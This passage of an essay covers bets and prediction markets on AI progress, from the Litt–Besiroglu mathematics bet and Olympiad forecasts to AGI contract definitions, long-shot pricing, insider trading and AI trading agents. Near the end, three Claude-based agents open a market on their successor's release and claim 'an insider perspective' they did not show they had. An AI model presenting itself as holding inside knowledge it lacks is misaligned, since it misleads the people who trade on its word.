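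Traders on Besiroglu's market had given AI a 63% chance in October 2025. The price fell to 56% by December, two months before Litt's statement, and was back at 63% in April, two months after it. A seven-point rise is small given that Litt, the market's only judge, had just said he expected to rule against himself. But by "expect to lose" he may have meant little more than a 60% chance, and traders still had to consider whether AI would be able to do the task repeatedly and cheaply. At 63%, Besiroglu's side of the original bet was worth about $380 to him (0.63 × $750 − 0.37 × $250).

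On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. An internal version of the company's model Astra had found the arguments. Litt conceded within days. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at its regular prices for a similar model.

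A bettor who cares only about money should never concede early. Suppose Litt thought he still had a 5% chance of winning. His expected loss from waiting would have been 0.95 × 750 − 0.05 × 250, or $700, so conceding cost him an extra $50 and several years' use of the money. An early concession is therefore more believable than an early claim of victory, like the one Scott Alexander made after three months and had to withdraw. Conceding also benefited Litt, because a skeptic who promptly admits a mistake is more credible the next time he says what AI can't do.

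### What he thinks he got wrong

Litt told Be Giant that he had wrongly expected progress to be slower and AI to do mathematics in a more human way. In early 2025 the models seemed to know everything, and a person with that much knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he inferred that they lacked some essential abilities.

Some of those abilities turned out to be easier for AI to acquire than he had thought, and others unnecessary. He thinks the models still lack many skills that mathematicians use, but are so far ahead of people in other respects that they can often do without those skills.

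This also means that winning the bet proves less about AI than Litt had assumed. He had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true." In August 2026 he thought the high-quality work AI could do was a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), recorded after the concession, he discusses what he thinks is still missing, including intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

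His wider view changed most about his own profession. He expects academic mathematics to need rapid reform, and he thinks AI could start a period of great growth if universities and funders adapt. He said that losing was probably better from a scientific point of view.

Some onlookers had expected a win for Besiroglu to mean much more. One trader on his market argued that it would basically imply that a singularity, or runaway growth in AI's abilities, was underway. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 a paper, AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. A hundred times that output would cost $400 million, and the trader guessed it would be worth more than all the mathematical research humans do in a year. AI companies could easily afford that, and the trader reasoned that they would spend similar sums to have AI design better AI.

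The arithmetic is fine, but the argument rests on two assumptions. One, which was also Litt's second mistake, is that AI able to write some excellent papers can write a hundred times as many across all of mathematics. The other is that it can then do equally well at AI research. This is also doubtful, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing an idea for a better AI model may require an expensive experiment.

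### Did AI go on to meet the terms?

Litt said in August that AI had not yet met the terms but would very soon. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof easily passes the test of quality. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the center line of a strip. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows farther along the strip. The new proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

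Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof. It relies partly on techniques developed by Maksym Radziwiłł, who said most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. A result this important would be remarkable even in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

Cost and autonomy are harder to judge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 of computing for each result in OpenAI's October release. But OpenAI says that the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure, so the proof may have cost far more. The company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot easily check how much guidance the model received on the others.

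The release as a whole is better evidence that AI can do this repeatedly. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the standard procedure cost $400,000 to $4 million. At $100,000 a paper, that is the price of 4 to 40 papers of *Annals* quality. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and say that the release covers 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rate as the most important. AI therefore probably produced top papers cheaply enough, at least across mathematics as a whole. The bet covers only number theory, but the release includes several major results in that field. One is a 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the problem of whether there is an algorithm for determining if any given equation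 has a solution in fractions.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in November, does not fit the terms neatly, because Litt had made his exception for an AI that proved the hypothesis autonomously. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, after which Anthropic's Claude "far outpaced" him. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) also points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof required.

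The terms also leave open whether a paper's quality includes its readability, and a great theorem can come in a badly written paper. In August, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had settled a famous question outside number theory, about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that the accompanying paper, nearly 100 pages long, was "so poorly written."

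AI probably met the terms within about two months of the concession. The remaining doubts are about facts OpenAI hasn't published, and Litt had said he would resolve unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor.

### Caplan's midterm

Bryan Caplan changed his mind even faster. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT the latest midterm from his labor economics course, graded it as he would a student's, and gave it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would be able to get an A on at least five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Barnett had been on the skeptical side of the 2022 bet with Besiroglu, so both people who lost that bet later bet on AI against someone else.

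By the end of March, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which got an A on the same midterm. Some readers suspected that the model had learned the answers from Caplan's blog post about the exam. He gave it a new midterm, and it got another A.

Caplan had not yet lost, because the bet required five exams and there had been only two midterms. But he wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He said he expected to lose, which would end his unbroken run of wins.

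Caplan's record shows good judgment about a particular kind of question. He often wins by betting that something dramatic won't happen, as he did with Elizabeth Warren. That strategy works well in politics, where most dramatic predictions fail, but badly in AI, where performance can improve from a D to an A in a few months.

His view of what AI will do to the world seems to have moved much less. He still bets against extinction, most recently with Greg Colbourn in 2026, and in his bet with Holden Karnofsky he is betting that the world economy will stay fairly ordinary until 2044. This may be reasonable, because thousands of students have earned A's in economics without transforming the economy, so an AI earning one is fairly weak evidence that AI will transform it. The A is much stronger evidence against any argument for slow progress that relied on AI being unable to reason about economics.

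### Olympiad gold at 8% and 16%

Some disagreements produce a clear result without a wager. In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden leaps. They looked for a question on which their views implied different probabilities and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes their published forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests up to 2025, counting only AIs built before that contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

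The systems that reached gold in July 2025, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each solved five of the six problems. Both men had thought this unlikely, and Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. How far the result should move an onlooker depends on that ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

odds on Yudkowsky's view afterwards = odds before × (0.16 / 0.08) = odds before × 2.

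Someone who had considered the two views equally plausible should move from 50% to about 67% for Yudkowsky's, and someone who had started at 10% should move to only about 18%. The event surprised both forecasters, and only the difference between their forecasts helps to choose between their views. If Yudkowsky had said 80%, the ratio between the forecasts would have been 10, and the person who started at 50% would have moved to 91%.

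Yudkowsky said "at least" 16% because he had spent little time on the question. He may have privately believed something higher, but he can't claim credit for a number he didn't publish. Anyone more optimistic than both he and Christiano were did better still. A forecaster who had said 60%, for example, would have given the outcome 3.75 times the probability Yudkowsky did and 7.5 times the probability Christiano did.

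If AI had failed, the evidence would have been even weaker. Christiano had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, so the onlooker who began at 50% would have moved only to 48%. Onlookers usually learn almost nothing from a bet on an event that both sides consider unlikely, though they occasionally learn a moderate amount.

Another of Christiano's forecasts held up. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, which by his definition was the sixth problem in 2025, and both systems failed to solve it. Progress toward gold also looked more gradual than sudden, since a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard the year before. The result therefore favored Yudkowsky's number but did not clearly support the theory of sudden leaps behind it.

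They had also left some room for dispute. The contest that inspired the forecast, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI's developers to release it as open-source software before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. That caveat mattered because neither company had released its system in advance.

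Traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by passing the previous year's exam. One thought this should count if the developer confirmed that the model had never been exposed to the problems. Another pointed out that the forecasts required a system built before the contest. Before anyone knew the result, Christiano ruled that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad. The ruling went against his interest in one respect, because the outcome would then depend on the most advanced models.

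The market had risen above 80% months before the contest, so many onlookers had already changed their minds by the time the medals were awarded. The market didn't resolve until 9 December, nearly five months after the contest. Litt similarly told readers in February what he formally conceded in August. People who wait for a bet to settle before changing their minds may be ignoring most of the evidence.

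### Wagers with incomplete terms

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company xAI, expected faster progress in mathematics than Besiroglu did. In 2024 he said he had moved his target date for a superhuman AI mathematician from about 2029 to 2026. He also bet on AI mathematicians, but the terms survive partly as screenshots, so outsiders can't easily tell who won.

The missing wording matters because "superhuman mathematician" can mean at least two things. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI has recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. By that standard, Szegedy's date was excellent. If the term also covers building theories and choosing good questions, Litt would say that AI still falls short. The terms of Besiroglu's bet, by contrast, are on one page with Litt's later clarifications, so anyone can look them up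 and argue about a specific condition.

### Bets that believers lost

Believers in fast progress have lost bets too. The clearest example dates from 1968, when the Scottish chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to more than £1,000. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, and won 3½ to 1½.

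The researchers had been badly wrong about the date, despite knowing far more about computers than Levy did, but they were right that a computer would eventually beat him. Chess 4.7 won one game of the match, and in 1989 a later program, Deep Thought, beat Levy 4–0. The researchers' estimate of ten years was about half the true figure. An onlooker in 1978 should have trusted AI researchers' dates less, but should not have concluded that computers would never beat masters.

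Recent believers in short timelines have often made claims that would have lost them a bet if anyone had taken the other side. Victor Taelin, who runs the software company HOC, said in 2024 that he would bet up to $100,000 that HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks his prediction as false.

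Taelin's definition was narrow enough to check, and other companies' models have since become very good at proving theorems. But he had predicted his own company's success as well as progress in AI. The failed prediction doesn't seem to have changed his overall view much, since he later predicted that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026. Like Musk, he didn't have to pay anyone for being wrong.

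A bet can also go to the person with the worse forecast. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. If McLau had bet at even odds, he would have lost. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months after his deadline, though the model came from a different company. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who shared that view and bet against McLau would have won, even though his forecast was off by about nine years and McLau's by less than one.

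Simply counting wins and losses is also misleading because believers can win sooner than skeptics. In a bet that AI will do something by a certain date, the believer wins as soon as AI does it, but the skeptic has to wait for the deadline. If 100 bets are made on the same day with five-year deadlines, and believers win half of them at an even pace, then after two years believers will have won all 20 of the bets settled so far. The final score will be 50 to 50, but skeptics won't win any bets until the deadline.

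This bias affects the recent record. Litt conceded more than three years early, and Caplan already expected to lose with almost six years left. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, said he had won a one-penny bet that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and told his opponent to keep the stake.

The bias affects only when people learn the results, so it can't explain the whole record. The skeptics who lost these bets had expected AI to fail by the deadline, and it succeeded years early. But the bias does mean that the wins for believers have come first. Marcus, the skeptic, can't win his ten-task bet with Brundage before the end of 2027 unless Brundage concedes early, and Colbourn doesn't have to repay Grilo until January 2028.

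## How prediction markets price distant AI events

Marcus and Colbourn have to wait for a deadline or a concession, but a trader on a prediction market can sell as soon as someone else wants to buy. The price also gives onlookers a running estimate of the event's chances. Prediction markets work well for elections but less well for AGI, because AGI contracts can take years to pay out and their prices depend heavily on what counts as AGI.

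### From price to probability

Like Hanson's rain coupons, most contracts come in YES and NO pairs, and one of each pair will pay $1. The two prices should therefore add up to about $1. If YES cost 30 cents and NO cost 65, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and be sure to collect $1. Traders who did this would push the prices up until the total was about $1.

Suppose YES costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 40% chance. She expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys the cheapest ones on offer, and the next buyer has to pay more. She stops when the price reaches 40 cents or she runs out of money. On Manifold, a formula sets the price, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side, but a modest trade can move the price a lot in a small market. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader spent 500 units of play money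 on NO and lowered the probability from 23% to 15%. The site gives new users 1,000 units.

The price depends on traders' money as well as their opinions. Maresca (2026) reviews the theory in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Under one common assumption about how people treat risk, the price equals the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their budgets. If one trader has $900 and thinks the chance is 20%, and another has $100 and thinks it is 80%, the price settles at 26 cents. Under other assumptions, the price is only a rough guide to the average belief.

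Researchers judge a market by its calibration. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) defines a market as calibrated if contracts trading at a price p pay out with frequency p, so about 30% of events priced at 30 cents happen. Markets have a good record on elections. A study cited by Maresca found that, over five US presidential races, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than opinion polls were 74% of the time. Nobody can yet compare the prices of long-dated AGI contracts with outcomes, because the contracts are still open.

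### Four sites and their definitions of AGI

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, take real money. By April 2026 their customers had traded more than $150 billion in total. Both have hosted questions about AGI, as have Manifold and Metaculus, but the questions differ from site to site.

Kalshi's contract, listed in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* gives the terms of a similar Polymarket contract, now expired.

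| Site | What people risk | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Real money | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| Polymarket | Real money | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | 0.1% shortly before the deadline (end of 2025) |
| Manifold | Play money | An AI can pass a demanding, adversarial Turing test | Average year 2036 (March 2026), then 2046 (May 2026) |
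| Metaculus | A public score | One system passes several tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | Median November 2030 (October 2026) |

Few people have put much money on AGI itself. Polymarket's 2025 contract attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000 of trading, or about $2.40 for every million dollars traded on Polymarket and Kalshi. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million. Traders on the two exchanges then gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026.

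Manifold's figure is the easiest to misread because the headline year in *AGI When?* is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can move by years. A trader noticed that the headline was 2031 although the market gave a 62% chance of a date before 2030. This spring, the mean rose by ten years in about two months while AI was improving quickly, and that drop in confidence is still hard to explain.

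The new mean also conflicts with other forecasts of the Turing test. The market allows no date later than about 2050, and each percentage point of probability placed before 2030 lowers the mean by at least 0.21 years from there. A mean of 2046 therefore allows at most about a 19% chance of a date before 2030. In autumn 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an AI passing the Kurzweil–Kapor version before 2030 at more than 50%, and Metaculus forecasters put it at 85%. About 1,100 people have traded in *AGI When?*, but evidently too few were willing to bet play money to correct the inconsistency.

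Metaculus has a larger group, with about 1,900 forecasters on its main AGI question. The middle half of their combined forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. In December 2025 the site's AGI median was May 2033, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, so it moved two and a half years earlier over the next ten months. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, which sets easier tests and doesn't require a robot, has a median of September 2027, so the choice of definition affects the median more than ten months of rapid progress did.

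### When a company only has to announce it

Kalshi's 44% is not the probability that anyone will build AGI by 2030. A laboratory other than OpenAI could build it, which wouldn't count, and OpenAI could announce it without convincing anyone else. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will have AGI before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would announce the fact. She also thinks that if it doesn't have AGI, there is a 30% chance it will announce AGI anyway, perhaps by using a weak definition. Her probability for the contract is

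0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42.

Her own estimate is 42%, so she would find Kalshi's price about right. But more than half of that 42% comes from the chance of an announcement she would consider false, and she thinks AGI at OpenAI is only half as likely as the price seems to imply.

In a Manifold market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025, one trader argued that the company reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, so an announcement was years away. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim it had AGI. Both were discussing the company's incentives to make an announcement, which have little to do with how capable its models are.

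Vague wording can cause the opposite problem, in which the market's creator decides later what the question means. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the prediction that AIs can do everything taught in a computer science degree. When a trader asked why this wasn't already true, the market's creator said he would require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That test is much harder to meet, because a degree doesn't teach everything a junior engineer does and experts rarely reach a consensus quickly. It also applied to anyone who had already bought YES based on the original wording.

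### Why long shots stay overpriced

Even a clearly worded contract can have the wrong price for years. Suppose the true chance of an event is 5%, but YES trades at 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy NO for 90 cents and collect 95 on average, a return of about 5.6%. If the contract takes four years to pay, she earns only 1.4% a year and risks losing her whole stake. A safe bond paying 4% a year is better, so she has no reason to make the trade that would help correct the price.

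The price can go surprisingly high before she has a reason to act. Let q be her credence, r the yearly return she can get elsewhere and T the number of years until the contract pays. If she cares only about average returns, she should buy YES when its price is below

q / (1 + r)^T,

and buy NO when the price of YES is above

1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T.

With q at 5%, r at 4% and T at four years, these limits are about 4 cents and 19 cents. At any price in between, she should stay out of the market. The range extends much further above 5 cents than below it because NO costs much more than YES, so a NO buyer gives up more interest. An onlooker who sees a price of 15 cents can't tell whether traders believe the chance is 15% or whether those who think it is 5% have found better uses for their money.

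Economists have found the same pattern in real trading. Maresca describes a study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early exchange. Prices were fairly accurate when a market had little time left, but at long horizons, contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and contracts on likely ones were underpriced. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found the same bias on Kalshi and Polymarket in every subject it examined. Larger traders did not remove it, and in Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than single-contract trades.

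Kalshi's AGI prices from April are consistent with this bias. They imply that OpenAI's chance of announcing AGI, if it hadn't already, was roughly 20% a year for the rest of 2026 and about 13% a year from 2027 through 2029. One would normally expect the chance to rise as models improve. Traders may have had a particular reason to expect an announcement in 2026, but the cheapest of the three contracts may also have been overpriced.

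The cost of tying up money can't fully explain that price. A NO contract at 85 cents would have returned nearly 18% in less than nine months if OpenAI made no announcement. Someone who put the chance of an announcement at 5% would have expected a return of about 12%, far more than a bond pays. If 15% was too high, traders with money disagreed, disliked the risk or weren't paying attention.

### Interest, loans and shorter contracts

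Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began paying it in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, at rates similar to those on savings accounts. If the trader in the example earned 4% a year on her NO contracts, her expected return would rise from 1.4% to a little over 5% a year. That would give her a reason to bet against the overpriced long shot, though someone who expects 7% from stocks still wouldn't have one.

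A contract that pays interest is still riskier than a bond. The exchanges pay interest on the current value of a position. In Maresca's example, a trader pays $500 for 1,000 contracts and the price then halves, so she earns interest on only $250. She can also lose the full $500.

Too few long contracts have resolved since the exchanges introduced interest for anyone to measure its effect directly, so Maresca ran a simulation with AI language models as the traders. He varied whether a contract paid after four days or two years and whether positions earned interest, while keeping the information the same. Because he had set the true probability, he could measure errors exactly.

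Without interest, the traders put 75% of their wealth into the market when it paid after four days but only 17% when it paid after two years. Interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. But even without interest, the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points. An extension of an earlier theoretical model had predicted about 6 points, and Page and Clemen's data gave 4.7 to 10.9 points.

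The simulation is good evidence that interest draws people into long-running markets. It's weaker evidence that the bias is small, because language models tend to trade more rationally than people do. Some of the bias on real exchanges may come from people who enjoy betting on long shots, and paying interest on balances wouldn't change that.

An exchange could also lend traders most of the money they have tied up, as Manifold has at times done with its play money. If the trader borrowed 81 of the 90 cents she paid for NO, she would have only 9 cents of her own at stake and would still expect to gain 5 cents, before any interest on the loan. But if the unlikely event happens, her contract becomes worthless, and the exchange loses 81 cents unless she repays it from other funds. Manifold can create more play money to cover such losses, but a real-money exchange would have to demand collateral,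 which would tie up capital again.

The simplest remedy is to trade shorter contracts. As the deadline for Polymarket's 2025 contract approached, the price of YES fell to a tenth of a cent, so 1,750 contracts sold for $1.75 in total. Prices can be this accurate when traders get their money back within days.

However, people who want to know about 2030 need more than a contract for this year. One option is to bet on what forecasters will think later. Manifold's 2026 questions include whether Metaculus' AGI estimate will be earlier than 2030 at some point during the year. A trader who expects AGI in 2029 could win that bet by December if other people come to agree with her. Hanson's Wegener could have made money similarly by selling his bets as opinion moved toward him. But such a contract measures expected opinion, so it can pay out even when forecasters merely follow one another.

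### Markets on human extinction

None of these remedies works for extinction, because a YES holder who is right will be dead when the contract should pay. This gives traders an incentive to bet NO, as the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out.

That incentive is weak as well. In June 2026, a Manifold market with 814 traders gave a 14% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, according to Accrue. A trader certain that this won't happen could buy NO at that price and expect to gain 16% over more than 73 years, or 0.2% a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that such markets trade "more like opinion polls". Traders can still profit by buying YES and selling it to someone more worried, but they are then betting on how fear will spread rather than on whether AI will wipe out humanity.

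Scored forecasts have the same flaw. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The site can score a forecaster only if people survive, so she gets the best score by answering zero, whatever she believes. Many forecasters probably answer honestly anyway, but the scoring gives them no reason to. Prepaid bets avoid this problem because the optimist pays the pessimist up front. An exchange would struggle to offer such bets because it would have to trust thousands of anonymous customers to repay.

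### Trading on unreleased models

AI company employees may know when a model will come out, and they can profit from that knowledge by betting on its release date. In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, wrote that the employee had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report, adds that the company did not name the employee or describe the trades. OpenAI's policies forbid staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

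Polymarket traders can hide their names, but a public blockchain records their transactions. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* describes 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 newly created wallets bet $309,486. The timing and the new wallets are consistent with insiders hiding their identities, though some of the bettors could have followed public hints or copied one another. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the employee it fired owned any of the wallets.

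Informed trades make prices more accurate, and exchanges once encouraged them for this reason. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Kalshi and Polymarket courted people with inside information as a source of "signal". The browser trades, however, gave the public at most 40 hours' warning of a product launch, which is of very little use. Inside information about whether AI research will soon run without people would be far more useful, but an employee with such knowledge has less reason to trade on it, because the contracts may take years to pay.

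The insider's profit comes from whoever took the other side of the bet. Outsiders who expect to trade against OpenAI's staff will demand better prices or leave, and the market may then have too few traders to produce a useful price. Hanson's imaginary laboratory, which bought bets before publishing its measurement, had at least paid for the experiment, while an employee who bets on a release date profits from information that the employer paid for.

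Trades can also reveal secrets unrelated to money. In 2023, people who knew about the Center for AI Safety's forthcoming statement on extinction risk revealed it through a Manifold market more than a week early, and the center asked the site to delete the market. The consequences can be much more serious when traders bet real money. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same problem in war. A competitor or an enemy can learn from a sudden price change without knowing who caused it.

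The exchanges have become stricter. In February 2026, Kalshi suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and reported him to federal regulators. The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about the star, with what the company called "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. Kalshi had never before published the result of such an investigation, according to GBH (2026). Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie (2026), *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The editor's case partly supports this argument, but a single well-timed bet from a new account is much harder to recognize than a long winning streak.

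US law covers some of this trading. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that contracts on a federally regulated exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A company's own rules apply to its employees wherever they trade, but the company can enforce them only if it learns of the trades.

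Some insiders can also cause the event they bet on. Kalshi settles its AGI contract on OpenAI's own announcement, so the people who choose the company's words could decide who gets paid. Trading on those plans would break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also has a deal with Kalshi, and ChatGPT began displaying the exchange's World Cup odds in July 2026 (Dina (2026), *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). The deal gives OpenAI no obvious reason to announce AGI, but a contract that depended on independent tests would raise less suspicion.

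### AI systems as traders

AI systems now trade on these markets. In *Prediction Arena*, one of the first careful tests, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, and could search the web before trading. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

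All six models lost money on Kalshi. Their losses ranged from 16% to 30.8% and averaged 22.6%. The models that did best were more accurate in their initial predictions and better at profiting from correct ones. Doing more research made no difference. The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for any market instead of choosing from a fixed list of 29 series, but they also traded there for only four weeks.

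One of the models won 71.4% of the Polymarket contracts it held to settlement, but a trader who pays 75 cents per contract needs to win 75% of the time to break even. To make money, a model has to be right more often than the prices imply, so it has to beat the other traders.

Specialized systems, which guide an ordinary model through a long research process, have done far better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, reports that the startup Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A gambler betting at fair odds has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying his money that much. With enough people trying, someone might still do it by luck, but Preseen's system also finished third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, behind two humans.

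Much of the advantage seems to come from diligence, since an AI can check hundreds of markets a week, including small ones where a skilled person wouldn't earn enough to justify the hours. That also limits the profits. Preseen's founder told Scott Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals were competing for the rest. Professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots on Metaculus' tests in August, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

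Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to eventually bet on every question, because their labor costs almost nothing. He is less sure how well they forecast long-term and very unusual events. When he asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centers, they put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and he admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters' judgment the first time it seriously conflicted with his views.

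Some AI agents bet on their own successors. Three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 opened a Manifold market on whether Anthropic would release Claude 5 Opus before October 2026, and reported a price of 71%. They offered other traders "an insider perspective", but their comment didn't show that they knew the company's plans.

Cheap AI labor should make prices more accurate wherever the main obstacle is the time research takes. For distant events, the main obstacle is often capital. An AI might spot an overpriced long shot, but betting against it would tie up the owner's money for years at a poor return unless the exchange pays interest, so the owner will probably have the AI trade something else.

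## The Bay Area forecasting community and its conference

Austin Chen, Stephen Grugett and James Grugett started Manifold, where the three Claude agents opened their market, in December 2021. Many of the people who trade on AI questions there, or write about them, know one another, and several hundred of them meet each year at a converted inn in Berkeley. If they also make the same mistakes about AI, the prices are less reliable than you would expect from the number of traders.

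### Manifold and its changes of direction

The founders wanted to let anyone create a prediction market. Chen hoped to build a giant technology company, get rich and give the money to charity, and he modeled himself on Bill Gates and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison, was then a hero of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

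Manifold raised money from investors and charitable donors. Its founders also set up a charity so that traders could donate their winnings, as Chen recounts in *What happened to impact markets?* That charity became Manifund, which now funds many kinds of projects, including AI safety work. FTX's bankruptcy estate has sued Manifund to recover money that FTX's charitable fund gave it.

Manifold has changed direction several times. It tried a dating service, which a former developer now runs as a separate business. On 1 May 2024 it cut the value of its play money, mana, by a factor of ten. Winnings worth $1,000 to a charity in April would be worth $100 in May, so *harfe's Quick takes* urged users to donate before the change. Manifold then added a sweepstakes currency that people could redeem for cash, a legal way around US restrictions on betting on elections and sports.

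Fewer people used Manifold's sweepstakes than the company had hoped. In March 2025 Manifold, by then a team of three, told its investors that it had returned to play money and would earn its income from other companies through a job board and sponsored tournaments. It said a significant fraction of its active users worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Jane Street and the hedge fund Bridgewater. It planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting and to recruit more people from technology and finance, because recruiting more widely might "dilute our user base". Such people probably know more about AI than the average trader, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

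### Why Chen left

All three founders have since left Manifold. Chen left first and explained why in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* (2 April 2024). He wrote that the site had settled into small improvements, that its growth targets did not inspire him, and that he disliked seeing people become addicted to it. He had also lost some of his faith in prediction markets, because good questions take a lot of work to write, reducing an issue to yes or no removes much of what makes it interesting, and Manifold itself had failed to use its markets to guide its decisions.

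His last reason was AI. Since the release of ChatGPT, his most talented friends had changed jobs, but Manifold's plans had stayed the same. He thought AIs would probably do most of the betting and forecasting in the future, and that there was "not enough timeline left" to build a social network the size of Reddit or Twitter.

Chen gave up his unvested shares, which counts as a real bet on short timelines if we judge beliefs as Tyler Cowen does, by how people live rather than by their small bets. But he had enough other complaints that he might have left even if he had expected AGI in 2060. What he wrote about AI is more informative than his departure, because he named the kind of plan that short timelines rule out, one that succeeds only after many years of growth. His remark about Manifold's own decisions gives reason to doubt that markets will change how people act. Manifold's staff had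 more faith in prediction markets than almost anyone, and could create them more easily, but they still didn't use the prices to make decisions.

### Manifest and Lighthaven
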